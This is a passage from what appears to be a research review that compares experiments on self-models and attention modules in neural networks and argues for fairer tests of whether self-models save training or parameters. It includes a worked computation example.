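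| Premakumar and colleagues | Present | Present | Absent | Present | – | – |
| Farrell and colleagues | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Xie | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Wen and colleagues | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Partial |
| Cao and colleagues | Present | Partial | – | Present | Partial | Absent |

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. Piefke and colleagues moved the square at random only after training, and the square still revealed the window's row. Farrell and colleagues tested for added complexity without using a network of equal size, and they masked the saved attention scores for only one kind of sender.

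Wen and colleagues get a partial mark for equal size because they tested other models as controllers. Average accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower with a 552-billion-parameter controller than with their trained 4-billion-parameter one, but the reasoner without a controller still had 4 billion fewer parameters than the reasoner and trained controller combined. They get a partial mark for a borrowed signal because the trained controller also worked with reasoners it had not trained with, although in every test it read the text of the reasoner it was controlling.

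Cao and colleagues get only a partial mark for information because they fitted the decision rule to graded problems, which gave the harness information about the model's record that the other methods lacked.

### Less training or a smaller network

Defenders of self-models can accept that a larger network might do as well without one and still claim a benefit, because real agents have limited size, data and training time. A self-model is useful if it lets an agent reach the same performance with less of any of these. Wilterson and Graziano take roughly this position on their display.

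This is a good reply, but it changes what the experiments need to measure. Researchers would have to choose a target score and measure how much training each design needs to reach it, because a higher score after a fixed amount of training doesn't show how much training the self-model saves.

Saxena and colleagues come closest to this for data. They trained image networks with and without their attention module on different fractions of four datasets, and the networks with the module did better at every fraction. On Places365, which contains 1.8 million photographs of scenes, the module also helped the network reach a higher accuracy sooner. However, that result comes from a single run, and both networks later overfitted, meaning they began to fit quirks of the training images. The module also adds computation for every image, so learning from fewer images may not reduce total computation.

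Premakumar and colleagues claim that self-prediction makes networks more parameter-efficient. This would support the reply if a self-predicting network could do the same job as a larger ordinary one, for example with 64 hidden units instead of 128. Their experiments with handwritten digits don't show this, because ordinary networks already had an accuracy close to 100%.

Xie's results don't clearly support the reply, because the larger agent without modules did at least as well in the changing world with about the same number of parameters and the same amount of training. Wen and colleagues' timings are better evidence of a saving, but that saving may not depend on self-knowledge, because their controller reads only text.

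A proper test would train each design at several sizes and record the computation each needs to reach the target performance. Suppose an ordinary agent with 40,000 parameters needs 100,000 steps, while an agent with a self-model has 30,000 parameters in total and needs 60,000 steps. If computation is proportional to parameters times steps, the self-model reduces it by 55%, from 4 billion units to 1.8 billion.

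The calculation should also include the computation used to find good settings. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the weight of an auxiliary task needs careful tuning. If the researchers in this example had to try five weights, they would use 9 billion units and lose the saving, unless they could reuse the chosen weight for later agents. Both designs should therefore get the same amount of tuning.

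The same test should include an agent with random targets, because a training signal can greatly affect how fast an agent learns. In preliminary experiments by Piefke and colleagues, an agent rewarded for keeping the window on the ball reached a 93% catch rate in fewer than 6,000 rounds of training, while an agent without that reward was still catching only about 81% of balls after 80,000. If random targets saved as much training as self-prediction did, self-knowledge would not be the reason for the saving.

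Training should also continue until the scores stop rising. Wilterson and Graziano stopped after 150,000 games and tried only one size of network, so we can't tell from their results whether the display reduces the training needed or raises the highest score the agent can reach.
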